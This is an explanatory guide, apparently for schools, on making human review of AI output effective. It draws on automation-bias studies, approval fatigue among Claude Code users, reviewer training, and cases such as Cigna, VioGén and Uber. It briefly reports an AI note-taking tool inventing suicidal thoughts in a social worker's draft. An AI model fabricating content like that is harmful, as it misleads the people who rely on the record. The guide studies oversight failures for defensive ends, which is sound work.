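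Cigna's monthly scorecards showed how many of these cases each doctor had cleared. An internal document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so errors were unlikely to be challenged. One patient who appealed, himself a doctor, had taken a $350 vitamin D test that Cigna called medically unnecessary. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a different line of business, patients appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures a congressional committee chair cited and ProPublica reported.

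Cigna called the original reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action against Cigna go ahead. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

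### Twice the output, the same careful reviews

Cigna designed its system for speed, but review can also become less thorough at a company where nobody intends it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

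By April 2026 each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI tool | 19% | 84% |

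The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. People's capacity for careful review seems to have stayed the same, and they approved the extra pull requests without comment or left them to machines.

There was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Developers reversed no larger a share of the changes than before, and the share that went into the product barely moved. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. A reviewer may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The company was an unusually keen adopter of AI, with unlimited tool budgets, so other companies may see smaller effects.

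Broader data show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for most of it.

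He et al. advise companies to pair any output target with targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance what can go through without human review. A school could do the same on the day it adopts an agent, before anyone falls behind on reviews.

### Approving every step

Many AI agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Users then face frequent small reviews, and some stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

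Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

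Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, and the real figure could be higher.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them for whole tasks, a far higher rate than for single commands. Plans are more debatable than single commands, so some of the difference would exist however carefully people read. Still, a reviewer can think properly about one plan more easily than about fifty commands. A school's agent should show the lead once, before it starts, which systems, dates and spellings it intends to search, rather than ask her to approve each record it opens.

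### Report the net time

A fair test of whether an AI tool saves time counts the time taken with and without it, up to the point where someone uses the result. With AI, that includes writing the request, waiting, checking, correcting, and dealing later with whatever the check missed. Claims that a tool saves time usually compare the AI's draft with a person's finished work instead. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI relieves an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand.

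Lijo uses GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, to show how much review time can matter. OpenAI's announcement said the models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task, and reviewing a draft takes 109. Reviewing every draft would limit GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, even if it never made a mistake. The GDPval paper's estimate, which includes redoing failed drafts, is between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

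People are also poor judges of the time they save. In a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, and Lijo notes that they misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. A METR follow-up pointed to a speed-up, so the 19% may no longer hold, but timing the work is still more reliable than surveying staff. The timing also has to include everyone involved. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, the 23 minutes saved on each transcript counted only the decision-makers' time, and a net figure would subtract the minutes that specialists spent checking the summaries.

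Lijo recommends reporting two numbers together: the time saved, and the change in the share of finished work that contains an error. An independent person should check for errors without knowing which work involved AI. Dividing the time saved by the extra errors gives a break-even time per error, which readers can weigh against their own view of the harm. In one experiment from the GPT-4 era, on a task chosen because the model did it badly, consultants who had AI and some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. The tool was therefore worth using only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

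Suppose the safeguarding lead needs 90 minutes to read a file and write her own summary. With the agent, she spends 3 minutes on the request, 72 on the check and 5 on corrections. She saves 10 minutes, although the agent's draft is ready 87 minutes sooner than hers would have been. If one more serious omission gets through in every 200 summaries made with AI, she saves 2,000 minutes for each extra omission, far below the 40,000 minutes that the school judged equivalent to a missed disclosure. The time saved would justify using the agent only if fewer than one extra omission got through in every 4,000 summaries. No school could measure a difference that small, so saving ten minutes is a weak reason to use the agent. A better reason would be that it finds records the lead would have missed, which could make it worth using even if it saved no time.

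## Choose and prepare the reviewer

A reviewer with an hour and every record open can still miss the entry that matters because she doesn't recognise its significance. Once a school has set the time for review, it has to choose someone who can recognise a serious error, and then prepare her for the ways this particular tool goes wrong.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Reviewers need to know the subject. A physics teacher, for example, knows that no force keeps a sliding puck moving, and a safeguarding lead knows that hunger and untreated toothache together can point to neglect.

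The reviewer also needs to know the particular person or class. In IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?*, Shawn Spooner, the technology chief of an advertising company, said that if his company's AI tool drew a mock-up billboard with Nike in a non-sporting setting, his staff would recognise a mistake that the AI had missed. In a school, a form tutor may know that the man listed as a pupil's uncle is a lodger who moved in last month.

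Schools are most likely to overlook the third kind, knowledge of how this AI system tends to fail. Aron Lindberg, who teaches information systems at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told IT Brew that reviewers should understand the data, how the tool works with it and where the tool is likely to misfire. Reviewers also need a way to inspect how the tool reached a result. A school can build much of this knowledge by keeping a list of its own corrections. After twenty source checks, the lead may know that the agent skips entries saved as general notes and confuses adults who attended the same meeting.

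Such a list also makes the work more interesting. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants disliked checking every answer but felt better about looking for undeserved marks once they understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses. However, a reviewer may find the familiar mistakes and stop there. The list also goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the model or the school changes the search settings.

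| | Worksheet | Safeguarding summary | Reply to a request for personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The topic, well enough to answer every question | Child protection, including signs that look minor one at a time | What the law lets the school disclose or withhold |
| Person or class | What this class has covered and who struggles with reading | The family, the adults in the home and earlier concerns | Who could recognise the people in each entry |
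| AI system | Plausible wrong answers, invented resources | Records it doesn't search, speakers it mixes up | Names it fails to remove, entries that use only initials |
| Reviewer | Class teacher | Designated safeguarding lead or a trained deputy | Data protection officer |

Few reviewers have all three. The data protection officer knows the law but doesn't know that only two pupils went to the chess final, so she has to ask the librarian who wrote the entry. A new safeguarding lead may need to talk to the head of year for ten minutes before she opens a file. Reviewers can ask for help as long as one person remains responsible for the finished check.

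If the school has to choose between a subject expert and a software expert, it should choose the subject expert and teach her about the tool. In a few weeks she can learn how the agent tends to behave, but an IT manager could not learn to judge signs of neglect in that time.

### Could she do the task without the AI?

The simplest test of competence is whether the reviewer could have produced the output herself. For a worksheet, the teacher answers the questions without the key. For a safeguarding summary, the school can use this procedure:

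1. Take a closed file that the reviewer has never seen, with no AI summary.
2. Ask her to list the facts that any summary of it must contain, and the questions that nobody followed up.
3. Have another experienced person make a separate list from the same file.
4. Compare the two lists and discuss every difference.

The other person can miss things too, so the second list isn't an answer key. But if the candidate overlooks a child's remark about being frightened at home and agrees at once that it belonged on the list, she needs more practice before she reviews live summaries.

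When people use AI for a job that nobody could do unaided, such as searching 40,000 emails, the test applies to the part that calls for judgement. The lead must be able to decide whether an email matters and whether the agent searched in sensible places, but she doesn't have to match its speed.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement. The doctors and radiologists in the experiments below were qualified to do the task themselves, yet many accepted wrong answers from a machine.

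### Why qualified people accept wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

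| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. In a review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 cases is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

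*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, tested nine readers on brain scans where the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the AI's mistakes, but in both studies less experienced people were swayed most.

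Experts probably do better because they can compare the machine's answer with their own view. They are least sure of that view in ambiguous cases, where a confident suggestion influences them most. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A safeguarding lead with a six-year file to check may therefore be more tempted to accept the AI's account than a less experienced teacher with twelve questions to check.

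### Trials with language models

Newer trials used chatbots, which explain their answers in fluent prose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered one such randomised trial, with doctors in Pakistan, as *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

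Doctors who got sound advice on all six cases scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who got flawed advice on three of them. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 23 points on the cases where it appeared. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, although nobody had told them to.

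The 20-hour course did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A school should at least be wary of treating a general AI course as sufficient preparation for a reviewer.

The errors in these trials were deliberate, so the results show how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often current models produce it. Average results with AI can be good. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. The evidence of harm comes from much smaller or weaker studies.

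Both findings can be true, because people can do better overall with a tool but worse on the cases it gets wrong, which are the cases a reviewer is there for.

The study closest to the safeguarding summary tests how reviewers handle an AI's omissions. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The group was small and the cases included unusually many AI errors. Still, an unmarked cancer resembles entry 7 in Callum's file, which the agent's summary left out, because nothing on the screen suggests there is anything to find.

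### Rare errors and wandering minds

Suppose the supplier improves the agent, and serious omissions become much rarer. The lead will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain.

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images missed the target 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security staff are also susceptible, and describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

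In 1,000 images, the 7% rate means 35 missed targets out of 500, and the 30% rate means 3 out of 10. The number of misses still falls sharply, so a more accurate tool is usually safer. But a manager who assumed that reviewers would still miss 7% would expect 0.7 misses instead of 3.

A small improvement in an AI tool could let more errors through if it leads the reviewer to trust the tool more. Suppose the tool's serious errors fall from 50 to 40 in every 1,000 outputs, but the reviewer goes from missing 20% of them to missing 30%. Twelve errors would then get through instead of ten. So a school shouldn't shorten its checks after an upgrade just because the new version is better. The remaining errors may also be the subtle ones.

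Attention seems to be a large part of the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which the target appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, searchers may also get into the habit of answering "nothing there" so quickly that they respond before they have found the target.

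All of these people were searching images, and reading a pupil's file is different. The lead has more time for each file and knows what is at stake, which should help, but nobody has told her what the target looks like.

### Skills that fade

A reviewer who passes the competence test may fail it two years later if the agent has been reading the files instead of the reviewer.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 procedures done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

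This was an observational study, so the doctors' reliance on AI may not explain the fall. Differences in patients, season or workload between the two periods may have contributed. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss is permanent. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the question in a prospective trial, and is worth reading alongside the Polish study before quoting its figures.

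AI may also help beginners to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the later work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI, though six doctors are too few to settle the matter. A tool that points at a growth also shows the trainee what she overlooked, whereas an agent that hands over a finished summary gives a new safeguarding lead little practice in reading files.

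### Judge first, then read the AI's version

The most promising remedy is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the reasoning in a paper on software security. Let *b* be the chance that the AI makes an error in a given case, and *t* the chance that the reviewer would miss it. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is

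E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term is the average error rate multiplied by the average miss rate. The second, the covariance, is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors in the same cases where the AI makes them. Suppose the agent drops an important entry from 10% of files and the reviewer's average miss rate is 20%. If her misses are unrelated to the agent's omissions, 2 files in 100 go out with an omission. If reading the summary first leads her to miss 60% of the agent's omissions, 6 in 100 do, and the covariance accounts for the extra 4.

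Ghanem argues that reviewers who read the AI's answer before forming a view are no longer independent of it. His paper doesn't test this on reviewers, and the direct evidence is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial that compared doctors who got the AI's opinion first with doctors who got it second. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, so the order made no obvious difference to whether AI helped on average. The trial doesn't settle which order is better when the AI is wrong.

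People who record their own answer first can still be misled by a wrong AI answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave way to the AI 17 times.

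Even so, the remedy adds little work for a school, because a proper check already includes working the questions or listing the facts that must appear. The software could keep the summary hidden until the lead saves her list. Some reviewers will find that irritating, especially on a simple file, and a few will probably save an empty list to get past it.

Reviewers should also record why they change their minds. When radiology residents changed their first reading after seeing an AI's, some said that it had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others that they trusted it more than themselves (*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*). If the lead crosses a fact off her list after reading the summary, she should note which record persuaded her. If her only reason is that the summary sounded right, she may be trusting the AI without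 checking it.

### Prompts that force a second thought

"Cognitive forcing" features make people think before they accept a machine's answer, for example by delaying when it appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these features reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A school that judges its review screen by staff satisfaction could end up removing the features that reduce over-reliance.

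Qazi's team tested a gentler approach in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In it, 72 doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of the six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy score and a traffic light for each case. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

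That is a useful gain from something that takes a second to read, but the trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light was based on the average verdict of three other language models. Ghanem warns that models trained on much the same public data can share blind spots even when different companies make them. If all three judged that entry 7 was too minor to mention, the lead would see a green light beside the summary that left it out, and she might look less carefully than she would with no light.

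Plain warnings are even less effective. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. A note at the bottom of each summary that AI can make mistakes will probably achieve very little.

### Links to the source

Links from each statement to the record behind it save time, and could shorten a check considerably, based on the model in the previous section. They can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors in their study whether the AI's cited sources supported its answer, then compared what the doctors did.

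| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have belonged to harder questions. But the pattern fits the remark wrongly credited to Callum's grandmother, which came with a citation to a real entry.

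Showing reviewers which parts of an image influenced the AI doesn't solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A link should open the whole entry, not just the quoted phrase, so that the reviewer sees who was speaking. For catching omissions, a list of every record the summary does not cite is more useful. Callum's list would have ten entries, including two from the lunchtime supervisor and the school office. The lead could scan it in a minute, and it would show her the records that the links draw her attention away from.

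### Practice with known mistakes

Most software demonstrations use examples that work. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately began with ten correct suggestions to make their invented system credible. A school that trains its reviewers on the supplier's best examples unintentionally makes the system credible to them in the same way.

Practice files should mix correct summaries with ones containing the errors that matter, such as a missing disclosure, a softened phrase or a remark attributed to the wrong relative. The reviewer should find out straight away what she missed, because feedback seems to be important. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was adding short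 bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, though this also increased false alarms.

False alarms do harm in safeguarding too. After a morning of practice files with hidden disclosures, a lead may be too quick to see a missing PE kit as a sign of neglect, and a family may get a worrying phone call for no reason. Including correct summaries in the practice set helps reduce this risk, as does practising the decision about what to do next.

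Mixing test cases into the normal workload is another option, but the evidence that it improves attention is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen the images. Test cases are more useful for measuring a reviewer's catch rate.

### Unaided work and rotation

A reviewer who always starts from the agent's summary will eventually have nothing to compare it with. The lead should therefore read some files and write the summaries herself, perhaps one a month, and repeat the competence test on a fresh closed file each year. Sánchez proposes regular audits of doctors' unaided skill, but says the idea is his own and needs testing. The monthly exercise takes about 90 minutes for a long file, and it will be the first task dropped in a busy term unless the head puts it in the timetable.

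None of the experiments above tested rotating reviewers. Rotation might help, because a new reviewer may notice what a regular one has stopped seeing, and the study of mind-wandering suggests that long runs of similar checks are a bad idea. In safeguarding, though, if the reviewer changes every month, they won't know the child. It is probably better for the lead and her deputy to keep their own cases, check no more than two or three summaries in a row, and occasionally swap a file.

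### What an interface can and cannot fix

Reviewing is dull, which affects whether people do it properly. The low-prevalence study mentioned earlier found that people missed fewer rare targets when they were intrinsically motivated. False feedback also reduced misses, but a school could hardly use it on its staff.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, October 2026). An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors called the work tiring, boring and "like a chore". They had enough time and freedom, but they could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

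In the ninth week the researchers gave the tutors a new interface. Tutors could now filter conversations and choose which to review, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written. The filter and the sharing page were the most popular changes. All but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, though the tutors' doubts about whether the work mattered remained.

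The tutors had about three weeks with the new interface, and the study measured how the work felt, not how many errors they caught. The interface's most popular feature would be risky in a school. A tutor sampling thousands of conversations can reasonably pick the interesting ones, but a lead has to check every summary, including the ones that look routine. Sharing difficult cases with a deputy, within the limits of confidentiality, would suit a school better, as would telling reviewers what became of their corrections. For example, if the lead reports that the agent ignores general notes, somebody should tell the lead when the search has been fixed.

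The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, about how the assistant should behave, and they asked for a common standard. Faas and his co-authors argue that no interface can supply one, because somebody has to decide what the system should do and take responsibility for that decision. The same is true in a school. Two careful reviewers could read Callum's file and disagree about whether a forgotten PE kit belongs in the summary, and neither has missed an error until the school has decided what counts as one. The lead and her deputy should write down this definition, with examples from old files, before either of them reviews anything.

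## Give the reviewer the power to say no

Suppose the safeguarding lead has twenty minutes before the meeting. She has read Callum's file and found the two entries that the agent left out of its summary. Her time and expertise will help Callum only if she has the authority to correct or reject the summary, and many organisations have not decided whether she does.

### What authority consists of

Under UK data protection guidance, a reviewer should have the discretion and authority to alter a decision. In a school, that means five practical things.

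- She may correct, reject or hold back the output without asking anyone first.
- She sees it while that still matters. If the agent sends the summary to everyone at the meeting when it sends it to her, some of them will have read "no current concerns" before her correction arrives.
- Somebody will act on what she finds. She can rewrite this summary herself, but only the person who runs the agent can change a search that skips general notes. She needs that person's name and a date for a reply.
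- Delay and disagreement cost her nothing, either in her appraisal or in her dealings with a head teacher who wanted the page by four o'clock.
- She may say that she cannot do the review, because she lacks the records or the time, or knows the family too well.

The right to say that a review can't be done is the easiest one for software designers to forget. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", a lead who hasn't opened the file can't answer honestly. She needs a third option, "not reviewed", and that label should stay on the summary wherever it is sent.

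In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that human assessors must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

In safeguarding, a reviewer's power to stop a document must never delay help. If Callum says he hasn't eaten since yesterday, the lead acts at once and the summary can wait.

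### The manager who glanced at the red candidates

An organisation can put all five things in its policy and still not provide them. In 2026 the ICO reported on employers that use automated tools to score how well candidates fit a job, based on their written applications or skills tests. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers regarded the tools as decision support, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next round. The ICO concluded that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

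An ICO case study describes a manager who can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but looks at the green candidates first, perhaps at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections rubber-stamped, so they count as solely automated even though a person clicked the button.

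This manager could still rescue a candidate marked red, but a large pile of applications and a colour code were enough to stop the manager doing so. The power went unused where it mattered most, since a wrongly rejected candidate needs a second look more than a green one does. The ICO found that applicants for the same job could be treated differently in this way, with a person weighing up the successful ones and an algorithm in effect rejecting the others.

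The findings concern who made the decisions, so they don't show how many rejected candidates deserved an interview. The ICO expects employers either to involve a person properly in every decision or to apply the legal safeguards for solely automated ones. It cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

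A school would have the same problem if its agent sorted pupils' files into "concern" and "no concern" and the lead always started with the first pile. Callum's file would be in the second. The software could show the files in random order and hide the agent's label until the lead has recorded her own view. Random order could delay urgent cases, so files marked urgent should still come first, as long as she gets to the rest.

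### When disagreeing takes longer than agreeing

Software can also make one answer easier to give than the other. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action officials should consider next. According to the Home Office, quoted in an ICO case document, a member of staff considers each recommendation and accepts or rejects it, with no targets for either answer.

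The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal papers about the tool and found them less reassuring. Officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one, which makes mistaken acceptances harder to correct. Privacy International argues that officials with large backlogs and demanding targets have strong reasons to accept.

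Both accounts can be true, because an official with no target for acceptances may still have to get through a certain number of cases. Suppose the official gets 60 recommendations a day, and 15 of them are wrong. Accepting one takes two minutes, and rejecting one and explaining why takes six.

| | Reasons for rejections only | Short reasons for both |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to accept | 2 | 4 |
| Minutes to reject | 6 | 4 |
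| Day's work if the official rejects the 15 wrong ones | 180 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Day's work if the official accepts all 60 | 120 minutes | 240 minutes |

If we assume some invented but plausible times, an official who never disagrees saves an hour a day under the first rule and nothing under the second. But the second rule makes the careful official work an hour longer than before, and the organisation has to provide that time.

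In August 2025 Privacy International, which opposes the tool, complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second algorithm (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). In Privacy International's announcement, an organisation whose clients are affected said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. The papers describe how the tool works, but nobody has used them to measure how many bad recommendations officials accept.

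A school can create the same imbalance by accident. If approving a summary takes one click but rejecting it means emailing the IT helpdesk and ringing the head, the lead will soon notice that rejecting is more work. Whoever sets up the system should time both and make sure rejecting takes no longer than approving.

### Spanish police and a risk score

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks the victim a set of questions and enters the answers, the software produces a risk score, and the officer then chooses protection measures that match the score. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), officers occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores. For women with the highest scores, the police may provide an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard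 the victim's house.

Officers could raise the score if they thought the danger was greater. AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show how many scores were wrong, and it may overstate how often officers agreed with them. If officers could only raise scores, they had to keep any they thought were too high. Raising a score also commits the police to more protection work, which gives officers at a busy station a reason not to do it.

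The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid in 2022. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions about her, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody and was free the next day. Seven weeks later he killed her and then himself. Nobody can know whether a higher score would have saved her, but the officers did not use the only power they had to disagree with the rating.

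In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system, after officials had faced questions about how well it worked (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new version would drop the "no risk" category and require more detailed information from the police (StopVAW, *Spain*, 2025). The University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government describes a form with 39 risk indicators and four levels, from low to extreme, and officers may still adjust the result upwards.

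Dropping "no risk" removes a label that could falsely reassure both the police and the victim. But Hemid's rating was "low", and that category remains. Better questions may produce better scores, but they don't give an officer with a queue of cases more time or encouragement to disagree with a score.

### What Uber could not show

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for automated decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how people drove and what customers thought of them. The regulator found that the software blocked drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and sometimes permanently for ratings that stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case with the Dutch one, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

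Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never made them permanent without a human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivation for low ratings. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber called the fine disproportionate, citing its figure of 126 drivers deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

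Even in Uber's version of events, human review of a suspected fraud came after the driver had lost access to work, so a driver cleared a week later would still have lost a week's earnings. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at these decisions first.

The fine may not stand. PPC Land reports that Uber has appealed it and is still contesting two earlier fines from the same regulator. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million*, note that Uber has since stopped the practices it was fined for.

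A separate case from 2023 is more useful to someone setting up a review, because the company could point to actual reviewers. Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to end their accounts for fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software only detected possible fraud and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Its internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court still found three of the four decisions to be solely automated. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted those drivers or heard their side.

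The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, and the court thought it plausible that a person had been involved. An interview is some evidence of that, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer was free to disagree with the software. For the other three, WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, reports that Uber failed to show that its manual checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples of a driver whose conversation with the risk team had decided whether the account stayed open.

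Two reviewers and a written protocol were therefore not enough without evidence of what the reviewers had done. A school that relies on its lead's power to reject summaries should record which ones she rejected, why, and what happened next.

### Blame without control

When an unchecked error causes harm, people tend to blame the person who approved the output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation that chose it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

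The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that social workers who use AI to write up their conversations could face professional or legal consequences for the tools' inaccuracies. Its interviews turned up one draft that contained invented suicidal thoughts. In Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the Institute says employers and policymakers aren't fully dealing with the risks and leave frontline workers to manage them alone. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) passes on a report that social workers carry full accountability despite a lack of training and guidance.

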